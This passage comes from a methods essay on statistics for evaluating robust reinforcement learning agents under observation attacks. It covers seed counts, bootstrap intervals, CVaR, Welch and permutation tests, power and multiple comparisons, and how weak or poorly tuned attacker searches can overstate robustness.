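Agarwal and colleagues found that intervals for the median and the IQM were good with as few as ten runs per game. A position paper by Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), *Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*, puts the number much higher, at about 100 seeds for each algorithm and environment, and argues that rigorous benchmarking will often require more computation than researchers can afford.

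These findings conflict less than they appear to. Ten runs on each of 26 games give 260 scores, and the interval is for a summary of all of them. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the bootstrap is less useful for the mean score on a single task when there are few runs. They also drew their small experiments from a fixed collection of 100 runs per game, so their test would be unlikely to reveal problems caused by very rare failures.

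Rare failures make the bootstrap unreliable because it can only resample observed results. Suppose that a defended agent scores about 3,000 under attack in 95% of training runs, give or take 100, and scores 0 in the other 5%. The method's true mean is then 2,850. If no run in an experiment fails, the bootstrap interval is narrow, lies close to 3,000 and almost always excludes the true mean.

| Training runs | Probability that none of them fails |
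|---|---|
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 36% |
| 50 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.6% |

With ten runs, an interval labelled 95% would therefore contain the mean in about 40% of experiments at best. Close to 100 runs are needed to eliminate this problem. Ten might be enough if all the runs had similar scores, so the required number depends on the shape of the distribution. A researcher with only ten runs can't tell enough about that shape to know whether ten are enough.

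Defences sometimes fail outright, and robustness papers usually have few tasks to pool, so the pessimistic figure is probably the safer guide to the mean attacked return on one task. The interquartile mean (IQM) would give a more stable interval in this example, but only because it leaves out the failures.

### Choosing a statistic by its purpose

Even with unlimited training runs, researchers would have to choose which feature of the distribution of results to report. For example, two hypothetical defences, each trained 20 times, could be compared by conditional value at risk (CVaR). CVaR is the mean of the worst stated fraction of outcomes, here the worst 25% of training runs, or five runs per defence.

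| | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked returns | 2,000 in all 20 runs | 2,500 in 15 runs, 500 in 5 runs |
| Mean | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Median | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| IQM | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| CVaR, worst 25% of runs | 2,000 | 500 |

A and B tie on the mean, B does better on the median and the IQM, and A does better on the CVaR. All four summaries are valid. A company that will train many agents and deploy all of them should use the mean, since its total return depends on it. A researcher who wants to know how a typical run turns out can use the median or the IQM.

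Someone who will train one agent and deploy it should look at the CVaR or a low quantile, such as the score that 90% of runs exceed. For them, B's one-in-four chance of a bad agent is a serious drawback. But someone who can train three agents, attack each of them and keep the best may prefer B, because there is a 98% chance that at least one of the three is good. This works only if the attacks are strong enough to expose the bad agents.

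Low quantiles and CVaR are hard to estimate because they depend on the few worst runs. With ten runs, the CVaR of the worst 10% is the lowest score. Even with 21 runs, there is an 11% chance that none comes from the worst tenth of the distribution.

A weaker statement holds whatever the shape of the distribution. With 95% confidence, at least 87% of future runs will score above the worst of 21 independent runs. For five runs the figure is 55%, and it takes 59 runs to reach 95%. A table that gave the lowest score and the number of runs would let readers make this calculation.

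Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, proposed a set of measures that report such risks separately from average performance. They measure spread with the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, and risk with CVaR. They apply both ideas over time within a training run, between training runs and between episodes of a fixed policy. Researchers could compute the same measures on attacked returns. The CVaR between training runs is the relevant one for someone about to train an agent, while the CVaR between episodes matters to someone who already has one. (CVaR over a set of attackers is different again.)

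*Beyond Expected Return* (Flageat, Lim and Cully, 2024) deals with the spread between episodes. It uses "policy reproducibility" to mean a policy's ability to get similar returns each time it runs, not another laboratory's ability to repeat the training. The paper recommends scoring a policy by a lower confidence bound, $\text{mean} - k \times \text{standard deviation}$, where the user sets $k$ according to how harmful an unpredictable policy would be. Despite its name, this bound isn't the lower end of a confidence interval for the mean.

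The choice of $k$ can reverse a ranking. On Hopper in 2021, the ATLA agent with a memory and a smoothness penalty had a best-attack score of 1,772 ± 802, and the one with a memory but no penalty had 1,224 ± 191. The agent with the penalty has a much higher average return, but with $k = 1$ the scores become 970 and 1,033, and the agent without the penalty leads for every $k$ above about 0.9. To compare the training methods rather than these two agents, researchers could apply the same formula to the average returns of many agents.

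With only a few runs, it's better to print every score than to choose a summary. A box plot of five runs shows the minimum, the quartiles, the median and the maximum, which under the usual convention are the five scores themselves. A plot with one point per agent, with natural return on one axis and attacked return on the other, takes no more space. It would also show whether the agents that resist attack best have the lowest natural return, which separate summaries of the two returns can't show.

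## When is a small gain more than noise?

On Walker2d, Zhang and colleagues reported in 2021 that an ATLA agent with a memory and a smoothness penalty scored 3,239 ± 894 under the strongest attack they found, compared with 3,219 ± 1,132 for an ATLA agent with a memory but no penalty. They printed the higher score in bold as the most robust on that task and wrote that ATLA with the penalty outperformed all the baselines in all settings, a claim that rests on a gap of 20 points for Walker2d.

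The "±" is the standard deviation among 50 episodes of one agent, so the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{894^2}{50} + \frac{1{,}132^2}{50}} \approx 204$$

The gap is a tenth of its standard error, so the table gives almost no information about which agent is better. An experimenter would need about 41,000 episodes with each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 20 points. Even then, the result would apply only to these two median agents.

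A more recent gap looks less likely to be noise. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) proposes Advis, a defence that estimates a policy's worst-case return by reweighting episodes already played during training. On HalfCheetah, the best-attack score was 4,111 ± 729 for Advis and 4,028 ± 533 for RADIAL, the next best method. The "±" is again the standard deviation of episode returns, but here each attack ran for 1,000 episodes. If those episodes are the sample, the standard error of the gap is about 29, so the gap of 83 is about 2.9 standard errors.

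But Andam and colleagues trained each method with only three seeds, and they don't state how they combined the three agents' returns. Testing whether Advis trains more robust agents than RADIAL requires treating the agents as the sample, and they don't report how much the agents differ. If we assume that agents vary as much as episodes do, with standard deviations of 729 and 533, the standard error of the gap is 521 and the gap is 0.16 standard errors.

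The real variation between agents may be smaller. But for the gain to be significant at the usual 5% level with three agents per method, that variation would have to be about 37 points or less. In experiments by Henderson and colleagues, PPO's natural return on the same task had a between-run standard deviation of about 722.

The scores are also interquartile means over episodes, so they leave out the worst quarter. Advis scored almost the same under Robust Sarsa (4,119 ± 62) as under PA-AD (4,111 ± 729), although the second spread is about 12 times as large. A few disastrous episodes would widen the spread without lowering the score, so the plain means could rank Advis and RADIAL differently. The ratio of 2.9 is also approximate, because the scores are interquartile means. If the returns were normally distributed, the standard error of the interquartile mean would be about 9% larger than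 that of the mean, and the ratio would be 2.7.

Advis also had the highest best-attack score on Hopper, by 441 points, and on Walker2d, by 531. If all six methods were equally good and the three tasks were independent, the chance of Advis coming first on all three would be 1 in 216. The three results together are better evidence for Advis than the HalfCheetah gap alone, although more generous tuning of Advis could also produce them.

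### Testing the difference between two methods

A p-value is calculated by assuming a null hypothesis, usually that the two methods do not differ. Researchers call a gap significant when the p-value is below a chosen level, usually 5%. Each agent contributes one result to the test, so readers cannot run it from a table that lists only the median agents.

Welch's t-test divides the gap between two averages by its estimated standard error:

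$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2}}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is a method's average over its $n$ runs and $s$ is the standard deviation across those runs. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) uses the test to compare two versions of DDPG on HalfCheetah, one that explores by adding noise to its actions and one that adds noise to the network's weights. Over five runs each, the first averaged 3,523 with a standard deviation of 1,341, and the second averaged 4,905 with a standard deviation of 990. The gap is 1,382 and its standard error is 745, so $|t|$ is 1.85.

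The test converts t into a p-value using a bell-shaped distribution whose width depends on the "degrees of freedom", a number that grows with the number of runs. Here that number is about 7.4, which gives p = 0.10. Unlike the older two-sample t-test, Welch's version allows the two methods to have different variances. But if one method varies much more than the other, the test has little more information than that method's runs provide. With three runs per method, the gap may then have to exceed 4.3 standard errors to be significant, compared with 2.8 when the variances are equal. This can easily happen in robustness experiments, because a defence may produce steady results while the baseline's vary widely.

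The permutation test makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. If two methods are equivalent, the label on each run is arbitrary, so a researcher can reassign the labels in every possible way and recalculate the gap each time. The p-value is the share of reassignments in which the gap, in either direction, is at least as large as the real one. Even when every run of one method beats every run of the other, the real arrangement and its mirror image both count. This sets a floor under the p-value:

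| Runs per method | Possible arrangements | Lowest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 |

Suppose three defended agents score 2,900, 3,000 and 3,100 under attack, while three undefended ones score 600, 700 and 800. The permutation test gives p = 0.10, but Welch's t-test gives about 0.00001. The t-test's p-value is so much smaller because the test assumes normally distributed scores, which makes it almost impossible for the next defended agent to score 500. Three runs are too few to check that assumption, and a defence that fails in some runs violates it. A low p-value from the permutation test may reflect a difference in spread as well as in averages, because its null hypothesis is that the two methods have identical distributions.

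In the bootstrap test, a gap between two methods is significant if its 95% bootstrap interval excludes zero. With few runs, this test produces too many false positives, because resampled averages vary less than averages of new runs would and the interval does not account for error in the estimated spread. For normally distributed returns, the false-positive rate is roughly 12% with five runs per method and 18% with three.

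Colas and colleagues found much the same in real data. They trained one version of DDPG 42 times, then repeatedly drew two groups of equal size from these runs and tested for a difference. Since both groups came from the same algorithm, every significant result was a false positive. With five runs per group and a nominal rate of 5%, the bootstrap test gave false positives about 10% of the time and Welch's t-test slightly more than 5%. They suspected that Welch's test exceeded 5% because the returns were not normally distributed, as the histogram seemed to have two peaks. In this setting, a permutation test would keep its false-positive rate at or below 5% whatever the shape of the distribution.

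These rates come from one algorithm on one task, but they support the paper's advice to prefer Welch's t-test to the bootstrap test, to use the bootstrap test only with at least 20 runs, and to set the significance level below 5%. Two groups of five runs of identical DDPG code on HalfCheetah differed significantly (p = 0.031, bootstrap interval 259 to 1,564), as did Henderson and colleagues' TRPO runs.

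### How many runs does a gain need?

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. Suppose two methods have the same between-run standard deviation σ and their true means differ by δ. With n runs of each method, the gap between their observed means has a standard error of σ√(2/n). A two-sided test at the 5% level treats a gap in either direction as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors.

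The observed gap is scattered around δ, and 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. The test therefore has 80% power when δ is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors:

$$\delta = 2.80\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = 2 \times 2.80^2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2 \approx 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed. The table applies the rule to methods with σ = 800, the value assumed in earlier examples, and includes the two published gaps. The last column gives the probability that one new run of the better method beats one new run of the other.

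| True gain | Runs per method for 80% power | Chance that a new run of the better method wins |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 16 | 76% |
| 400 | 63 | 64% |
| 200 | about 250 | 57% |
| 83 | about 1,460 | 53% |
| 20 | about 25,000 | 51% |

The rule gives about one run per method too few for a t-test, and it is unreliable when it gives fewer than ten. If the two methods have different standard deviations, σ² should be the average of their variances.

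A robustness project is unlikely to train 250 agents per method, so researchers can detect a gain of 200 only if their runs vary much less than in this example. With σ = 200, detecting that gain takes 16 runs per method.

Colas and colleagues made such a calculation for their two DDPG versions, using the standard deviations from the first five runs. If the true gain was 1,382, a test with five runs would miss it 51% of the time, and a test with ten would miss it 19% of the time. These figures are for a one-sided test, which checks for a gain only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would need about 13 runs for the same 19% miss rate. With ten runs per version, they reported averages of 3,690 and 5,323 and p = 0.0037. A two-sided Welch's test on the printed averages and standard deviations gives p of about 0.011, so the result is significant at the 5% level either way.

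The weak point of the calculation is σ, which researchers have to estimate from a small pilot study. An estimate from five runs is about 6% too low on average and can easily be much further off. Colas and colleagues give the example of a true gain of 0.9σ. With the correct σ, the calculation gives 17 runs, but with an estimate 40% too low it gives only seven, which would detect the gain less than half the time. If results are normally distributed, about one in six five-run pilot studies will underestimate σ by at least 40%.

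They recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot study and more runs in the main experiment than the calculation gives. This is sound advice for estimating σ, but 20 runs is more than most robustness papers report for their main results. A safeguard that needs fewer runs is to repeat the calculation with 1.5 times the estimated σ and check whether the planned experiment still has reasonable power.

### Why significant gains tend to be too large

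A small experiment can detect a small gain only when chance makes the gain look large. If the true gain is 200, σ = 800 and each method has five runs, the standard error of the observed gain is 506, so the observed gain must exceed 992 to be significant. Any significant result in the right direction therefore shows a gain about five times the true one or more.

The table gives the average overstatement for several experiments. To keep the calculation simple, it treats σ as known.

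| True gain | Runs per method | Smallest significant gap | Chance of a significant gain | Average significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5 | 992 | 6% | 1,209 |
| 800 | 5 | 992 | 35% | 1,333 |
| 800 | 16 | 554 | 81% | 896 |
| 200 | 250 | 140 | 80% | 225 |

The first experiment also has a 0.9% chance of producing a significant result in the wrong direction, so about one in seven of its significant results would favour the worse method.

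If researchers publish only significant gains, this error enters the literature, and the average published gain will be 1,209 for a method whose true gain is 200. A second team that plans its replication around the published figure will conclude that seven runs are enough, but seven runs give it only about an 8% chance of finding any significant difference. If it finds none, the two results will seem to contradict each other even though both teams ran the same experiment correctly.

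Authors can make overestimated gains less of a problem by reporting every comparison they ran. Readers can roughly check a published gain by comparing it with its standard error. A gain of barely two standard errors from an experiment with low statistical power is probably an overestimate, even if the experiment was run carefully.

### When do shared seeds help?

Many researchers train every method with the same list of seeds. If a seed that gives one method a good run also tends to give the other a good run, subtracting the results seed by seed removes some of the noise. Let ρ be the correlation between the two methods' returns across seeds. For methods with the same standard deviation, the variance of the average difference is

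$$\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}$$

Pairing halves the number of runs required when ρ = 0.5. When ρ = 0, it doesn't reduce that number and makes the test slightly weaker. A paired t-test on five seeds requires a gap of 2.78 standard errors, compared with 2.31 for an unpaired test with equal variances.

Two algorithms trained with the same seed soon take different actions and collect different data, so their returns may be uncorrelated by the end of training. Researchers should calculate the correlation ρ from their results before assuming that pairing helps.

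In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026) study tasks whose rules change permanently after a hidden sequence of events, rather than robustness to attacks. They propose a method, TCIRL, that works out the sequence during training. They trained every variant with the same 50 seeds, an unusually large shared set, and tested every agent on the same 50 evaluation seeds.

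On one task, TCIRL had a final return of 83.6 (95% interval 83.5 to 83.8), and an agent that knew the sequence from the start had 83.7 (83.6 to 83.9). The interval for the difference ran from −0.3 to +0.1. Judging by the rounded figures, it would be about as wide if the runs were independent. Either the calculation did not pair the seeds, or runs with the same seed were hardly more alike than runs with different seeds.

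Pairing results is more promising when they share something that lasts throughout the experiment. Lee and colleagues, for example, attacked the same five agents before and after extra training, so differences between the original agents partly cancel. Two attacks on the same agent can also be paired, as can two defences that start from the same trained network. Using the same starting positions for every agent removes some of the chance variation from the comparison.

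A permutation test on paired results swaps the two labels within each pair. Five pairs allow only 32 arrangements, so the lowest possible two-sided p-value is 0.0625. Significance at the 5% level takes at least six pairs, so Lee and colleagues' five agents could not have reached it on this test even if the extra training had made all of them more robust.

### Adding runs after looking at the results

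Adding training runs after a non-significant result and testing again makes a false positive more likely. For example, a researcher whose first five runs give p = 0.10 might train five more and retest. If the researcher tests at the 5% level after each of two equal batches and stops at the first significant result, the false-positive rate is about 8%. With five batches, it is about 14%.

Sequential tests account for repeated looks at the results by using a stricter threshold at each look. For five equally spaced looks, testing at about 1.6% each time keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. With five runs per method in the first batch, a two-sided permutation test can give a p-value as low as 0.008, which would end the experiment. With four, the p-value can't fall below 0.029, so the first look could not find a significant difference.

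In 2023, Timothée Mathieu and colleagues introduced AdaStop, a sequential test for comparing deep reinforcement learning agents. Researchers train each method in small batches of runs and apply a permutation test after each batch. AdaStop sets its thresholds to limit the probability of any false claim across all batches and all pairs of methods. Once AdaStop reaches a decision on a comparison, that comparison needs no further runs.

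Sequential testing suits robustness experiments because the gains vary so much in size. Some defences raise returns under attack by thousands of points, and a few runs are enough to show it. A fixed plan of 20 runs per method would waste compute on those comparisons and still be too small to detect a gain of 200 points. A sequential test can stop early when the difference is obvious, but a small gain still takes many runs to detect. If the experiment reaches its maximum size without a decision, the researchers still don't know which method is better.

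### Many tasks and many baselines

In their main results, Andam and colleagues compare six methods on three tasks. Comparing one of them, Advis, with each of the five baselines on each task takes 15 tests. If none of the methods differed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 54%. The tests on each task share the same Advis agents, so they are not independent, but the risk is still far above 5%.

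The Bonferroni correction, which Colas and colleagues describe, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 15 tests, each p-value must be below 0.0033. A permutation test with five runs per method cannot produce a p-value that low, whatever the scores. It needs at least six. The correction also multiplies the number of runs needed for 80% power by about 1.8, so detecting a gain of 800 with σ = 800 takes 29 runs instead of 16.

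Holm's method gives the same protection as the Bonferroni correction and is never less powerful. It compares the lowest p-value with 5% divided by 15, the next with 5% divided by 14, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Bonferroni is easier to calculate by hand, but there is little other reason to use it.

How much a paper needs to correct for multiple comparisons depends on its claim. The claim "Our method is better on at least one task" needs a correction, because each extra task is another chance of a lucky result. The claim that the method beats every baseline on every task needs none if the paper makes it only when all 15 tests are significant. If even one comparison has no real difference, its test will block the claim at least 95% of the time. However, requiring every test to be significant lowers power. With one baseline, three independent tasks and 80% power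 on each, all three tests succeed only 51% of the time.

Authors can avoid much of the problem of multiple comparisons by naming one main comparison before the experiment starts, such as the new defence against the strongest earlier one, averaged over tasks. They can still report the other comparisons, labelled as exploratory. Testing the same agents at several perturbation budgets adds more comparisons, although the results at different budgets will be strongly correlated.

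### "Not significant" and "equal"

With five runs per method and σ = 800, the 95% confidence interval extends nearly 1,200 points on each side of the observed gap. If the observed gap is zero, the data are still compatible with a large advantage for either method. Finding no significant difference then reflects the small number of runs and is no reason to treat the methods as interchangeable.

Before claiming that two methods perform equally well, researchers have to choose the largest difference they would consider unimportant. The claim has support if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. Corazza and colleagues report that TCIRL ended within one point of the agent that knew the hidden sequence, and the interval from −0.3 to +0.1 is well inside that margin. They could be this precise because they had 50 runs with very similar returns.

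Confirming equality would be much harder in the robustness example. With σ = 800 and a margin of 200, researchers would need about 340 runs per method to have an 80% chance of doing so, even if the two methods were exactly equal. Most papers on robust agents cannot support that claim, so it is worth checking the numbers behind words such as "comparable" and "competitive".

For example, Zhang and colleagues call ATLA without a memory "competitive" with SA-PPO on HalfCheetah, where their table shows best-attack scores of 2,170 for ATLA and 3,028 for SA-PPO. They also write that it outperforms SA-PPO on Hopper and Walker2d, but in the same table SA-PPO leads by 1,076 to 976 on Hopper and by 2,908 to 2,213 on Walker2d. The Hopper gap is less than one standard error even as a comparison of two agents, while the Walker2d gap is more than three. The text may refer to an earlier version of the results.

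### The case against significance thresholds

Many statisticians object to dividing results into significant and non-significant ones. Results with p = 0.049 and p = 0.051 provide nearly the same evidence but get opposite labels. The null hypothesis that two different algorithms have equal average returns is also rarely plausible, so with enough runs even a trivial difference becomes significant. In Corazza and colleagues' traffic task, TCIRL's average return early in training exceeded that of a close variant by 0.7 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 0.9. The difference is probably real, but final returns on that task are around 64, so few users would care about it.

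The two rounds of the DDPG comparison show that a threshold can hide information about a result. The intervals in the table are calculated with Welch's formula from the averages and standard deviations that Colas and colleagues reported.

| Runs per version | Observed gain | 95% confidence interval | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,382 | −363 to 3,127 | No |
| 10 | 1,633 | 420 to 2,846 | Yes |

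The two experiments fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold, but their intervals show that the second confirmed the first estimate and made it more precise. The interval after ten runs also shows that the gain could be as small as 420 or as large as 2,846, which the word "significant" does not convey.

The main argument for significance thresholds is that they restrain authors. Without an agreed standard, authors can present any positive gap as an improvement, and results tables usually bold the highest score however small its lead. An author describing an interval in words can also be more generous than one who has to pass a test fixed in advance. This is a real advantage of thresholds, but publishing a confidence interval doesn't give it up. Readers who need a yes-or-no answer can still apply the threshold, because a 95% interval that excludes zero corresponds to a significant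 result at the 5% level.

An interval is only useful if it describes a quantity that matters. The raw gain in return is the natural starting point, but the chance that a new run of one method beats a new run of the other is often easier to interpret. With a gain of 200 and σ = 800, someone who trains one agent with each method will get a lower return from the better method in 43% of cases.

On HalfCheetah, Advis scored 83 points more than RADIAL under the strongest attack, a gap of 2% of RADIAL's attacked return. Without an attack, Advis scored 4,781 and RADIAL 4,054, a difference of 727. The strongest attack reduced Advis's return by 670 points and RADIAL's by only 26, so Advis kept 86% of its natural return and RADIAL more than 99%. A user who expects few attacks therefore has a reason to prefer Advis, while one who wants the same performance with and without an attack has a reason to prefer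 RADIAL. The differences in natural return and in points lost under attack are much larger than 83 points, but they also need intervals based on training runs.

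## How do attack search and tuning change the scores?

Two agents' returns under attack are comparable only if the attackers came about equally close to the worst case for each agent. On Walker2d, Nakanishi and colleagues tested an agent they had trained using PPO with a memory and SA-PPO's smoothness penalty. Its return was 4,323 without an attack and at least 3,967 against SA-RL and PA-AD attackers trained with PPO, the usual choice. Under the same perturbation budget, its return fell to 281 when the same two kinds of attacker were trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), another reinforcement learning algorithm.

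An attacked return is only an upper bound on the worst-case return, so a weak search can make an agent look robust. When many attacks are tried and the lowest average return is reported, noise tends to make that figure too low. Choosing a defence's settings by the same score that is reported tends to make the defence look too good.

### Weak searches

The SAC-trained attackers also changed which method looked best. The table gives the lowest average return on Walker2d for five agents trained with variants of PPO.

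| Agent | All attacks except SAC-trained ones | All attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1,961 | 540 |
| PPO with memory and smoothness penalty | 3,967 | 281 |
| ATLA | 3,284 | 2,359 |
| PA-ATLA | 1,765 | 1,625 |
| WocaR | 3,791 | 3,791 |

The agent with the smoothness penalty drops from first place to last. Each score is an average over only 20 episodes, so the agent may rank just below the undefended PPO agent by chance, but its fall from 3,967 is too large to be chance. On Hopper, the PPO-trained attackers did more damage than the SAC-trained ones to all five agents, so neither algorithm alone would have been enough for both tasks.

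Researchers working on image classifiers had met the same problem earlier. In 2018, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that experimenters want to know a model's worst-case error but can measure only its error under the attacks they run. If they select models by this measured error, they may end up with models whose damaging inputs still exist but are hard to find. Many attacks of the time followed the gradient of the classifier's output, so a defence could defeat them by making the gradient uninformative. Uesato and colleagues used searches that need no gradient and cut the accuracy of several published defences to near zero.

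Zhang and colleagues got a similar result on HalfCheetah in 2021, when they attacked an undefended PPO agent that had a memory. Its average return under the strongest of 30 Robust Sarsa attackers was 2,899, and their other older attacks did less damage. An SA-RL attacker lowered the agent's score to −886, the lowest of the seven agents on that task.

The best possible SA-RL attacker is at least as damaging as Robust Sarsa, because it can use any perturbation that Robust Sarsa can. Yet Robust Sarsa produced the lower score in 5 of the paper's 28 combinations of agent and task. Some of these gaps may be due to chance. The clearest gap is 424 points, or 2.6 standard errors, for the ATLA agent with a memory and a smoothness penalty on Walker2d. The SA-RL search therefore probably missed stronger attackers, even though it tried at least 100.

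### The size and range of the search

The number of learned attackers per agent has grown about tenfold since 2021.

| Work | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD | Episodes per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2021 | 30 | 100 to 200 | none | 50 |
| Andam and colleagues, 2026 | 432 | 600 | 1,296 | 1,000 |

The 2,328 attackers in the 2026 total come from 776 different settings, each run with three seeds. The SA-RL grid has 200 settings, no more than the upper end of the 2021 search. Andam and colleagues write that they used 6 to 14 times as many configurations as earlier work, but this ratio seems to include repeats of the same setting. Repeats still have some value, because an attacker can fail with one seed and succeed with another.

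The range of attack settings searched matters as well as their number. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues made the range depend on the defence. If an agent had trained against a learned attacker, they searched learning rates from 0.3 to 3 times that attacker's, and for other agents, from 0.3 to 3 times the agent's own. On Hopper, the attackers' policy learning rates were between 0.00009 and 0.0009 for the SA-PPO agent, and between 0.003 and 0.03 for the ATLA agent with a memory. Each range may suit its agent, but the ATLA agent was tested against attackers trained much like the one it had trained against.

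A small search can easily miss a failure. If a share $p$ of all attacker settings would expose the failure, an experimenter who draws $n$ settings at random will miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$.

| Share of settings that expose the failure | 30 settings | 200 settings | 776 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1% | 74% | 13% | 0.04% |
| 0.2% | 94% | 67% | 21% |

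The settings in a grid are not random draws, and neighbouring settings tend to produce similar attackers, so a real grid may miss more than the table suggests. Adding settings inside the grid won't help if exposing the failure requires a learning rate outside it or a different algorithm.

Andam and colleagues tested whether a random search could find equally strong attackers with less work. They trained Robust Sarsa attackers against PA-ATLA agents, using 7, 14, 28 and 56 random settings. None of these searches found a stronger attacker than the grid search did, although the larger ones came close. This is weak evidence that the grid's settings are better chosen. Assuming one search of each size, there were 144 grid settings and 105 random ones, so the strongest attacker would come from the grid 58% of the time even if random settings were just as good.

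### Do strong settings carry over to other defences?

Researchers could tune their attackers once and reuse the settings if the same settings produced the strongest attackers against every defence. To test whether they do, Andam and colleagues trained six defences and attacked each with PA-AD under 432 settings. For each defence, they listed the 5% of settings (about 22) that produced the lowest returns. They then compared pairs of lists using Jaccard similarity, the number of settings on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

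Two lists of 22 settings that share half their entries have a similarity of 0.33, while two random lists would share about one setting and have a similarity of about 0.03. The study found low similarity across the defences and concluded that researchers have to tune attackers against each defence separately. Researchers who tune their attackers on the baseline and reuse them on their own method would therefore tend to overrate that method.

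The conclusion is probably right, but low overlap is not quite enough to establish it, because an attacker's strength also depends on its own training seed. If many settings are about equally strong, the top 22 will depend partly on chance, and two lists for the same agent could differ considerably. Andam and colleagues used three seeds per setting but don't report the overlap between attackers trained with different seeds against one agent, which is needed for comparison.

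A setting just outside the top 5% may also be nearly as damaging as one inside it. It would be more informative to compare a defence's return under the settings that damage it most with its return under the settings that worked best against another defence. The Walker2d agent whose return fell from 3,967 to 281 shows that this difference can be very large, at least when the attacker's learning algorithm changes too.

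The same study shows why an average over attackers is a poor measure of robustness. Andam and colleagues sorted the returns of five agents under the 432 PA-AD attackers. One agent never failed catastrophically, even under the strongest attackers. Another did under some attacker settings, yet it had the highest mean and median returns of the five. Most settings in a large grid produce mediocre attackers, so these averages mainly reflect how an agent does against poorly trained ones.

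### The minimum or the average of the worst attackers?

Andam and colleagues recommend the minimum and CVaR over attackers as alternatives to the mean and median. The minimum is the return under the strongest attacker found. CVaR is the average return under the strongest fraction α of attackers. With 2,328 attackers and α = 1%, it is the average return under the 23 that did the most damage.

On HalfCheetah and Hopper, Advis had the highest CVaR at every α from 1% to 10%. On Walker2d, Advis did better than SA-Reg (SA-PPO's penalty under another name) up to an α of about 2%, above which SA-Reg did better.

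The minimum returns on Walker2d were 2,155 for Advis and 401 for SA-Reg. Since Advis never fell below 2,155, both averages must be at least that high where the two CVaR curves cross. If the curves cover all 2,328 attackers, the worst 2% are about 47, and most of them must have left the SA-Reg agent with much more than 401, so its worst failures came from a small number of attackers. SA-Reg also had the higher natural return, 6,129 compared with 4,627, which is a reason to prefer it for someone who thinks an opponent is unlikely to find those few attackers.

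The case for reporting the minimum is that, if the attacker may choose any perturbation within the budget, one damaging attacker is enough to show that the agent can fail, however many others are unsuccessful. The minimum also doesn't change when an experimenter adds useless attackers, whereas the CVaR can. Suppose an agent scores 500 under each of 5 attackers and 3,000 under each of 95 others, so that its CVaR at 5% is 500. If the experimenter adds 100 attackers whose training failed, each leaving the agent with 3,000, the worst 5% now consist of the original 5 and 5 harmless ones. The CVaR rises to 1,750, although the agent hasn't changed.

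One argument for CVaR is that it depends less on a single noisy score. Another is that real opponents may not be able to train thousands of attackers against someone else's agent, but α does not measure how many they can train. A more direct measure is the expected return under the best of $k$ attackers drawn at random from the pool. In the example with 100 attackers, the agent's average return is 2,875 against an opponent who trains one attacker, about 2,000 against one who trains ten and uses the best, and about 515 against one who trains 100. This measure also depends on which settings the experimenter put in the pool, but readers can compare $k$ with an opponent's resources.

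For a claim about worst-case robustness, the minimum score is the better choice. Reporting CVaR as well is useful because a large gap between the two shows that failures are rare among the attackers tried. CVaR should be reported with the full list of settings, and values from papers with different grids shouldn't be compared.

### Attackers from other training runs

Defences such as ATLA train an agent and an attacker together. The agent's return against that attacker is a poor test of robustness, because the two have adapted to each other and the agent has trained only against the perturbations that this attacker found.

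In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020), Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues trained each agent alongside a single attacker that disturbed the robot's motion rather than its observations. They then swapped attackers between training runs with different seeds. Agents that coped with their own attackers failed against attackers from the other runs. Training each agent against a population of attackers made it harder to exploit.

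The 2026 results suggest that the problem also affects perturbed observations. On HalfCheetah, the ATLA agent of Andam and colleagues had learned during training to withstand an SA-RL attacker. Its natural return was 5,401, but its return fell to 343 under the strongest new SA-RL attacker.

Swapping attackers between runs adds little computation to a search because it requires no further training. With 21 agents and the 21 attackers that trained alongside them, there are 441 pairings. Running each pairing for 50 episodes of at most 1,000 steps takes up to 22 million steps, about as many as training 11 new attackers for 2 million steps each. Attackers from other runs don't replace new ones trained against the finished agent, but they can expose failures that a new search might miss.

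### When the minimum is too low

A large search also introduces an error in the opposite direction. Each attacker's score is the agent's average return over a limited number of episodes, and the experimenter reports the lowest score. That score is likely to be low partly by chance, so it tends to understate the agent's expected return against that attacker.

Let $G_k$ be the agent's true average return under attacker $k$, and let $e_k$ be the error in the observed average. Then

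$$\min_k G_k + \mathbb{E}\big[\min_k e_k\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\min_k (G_k + e_k)\big] \;\le\; \min_k G_k$$

The middle term is the expected value of the reported minimum. It lies at or below the true minimum over the attackers tried, and this bias is at most the expected size of the lowest error. The bias reaches this limit when all the attackers are equally strong. If one attacker is far stronger than the rest, it almost always has the lowest average, and the bias nearly disappears.

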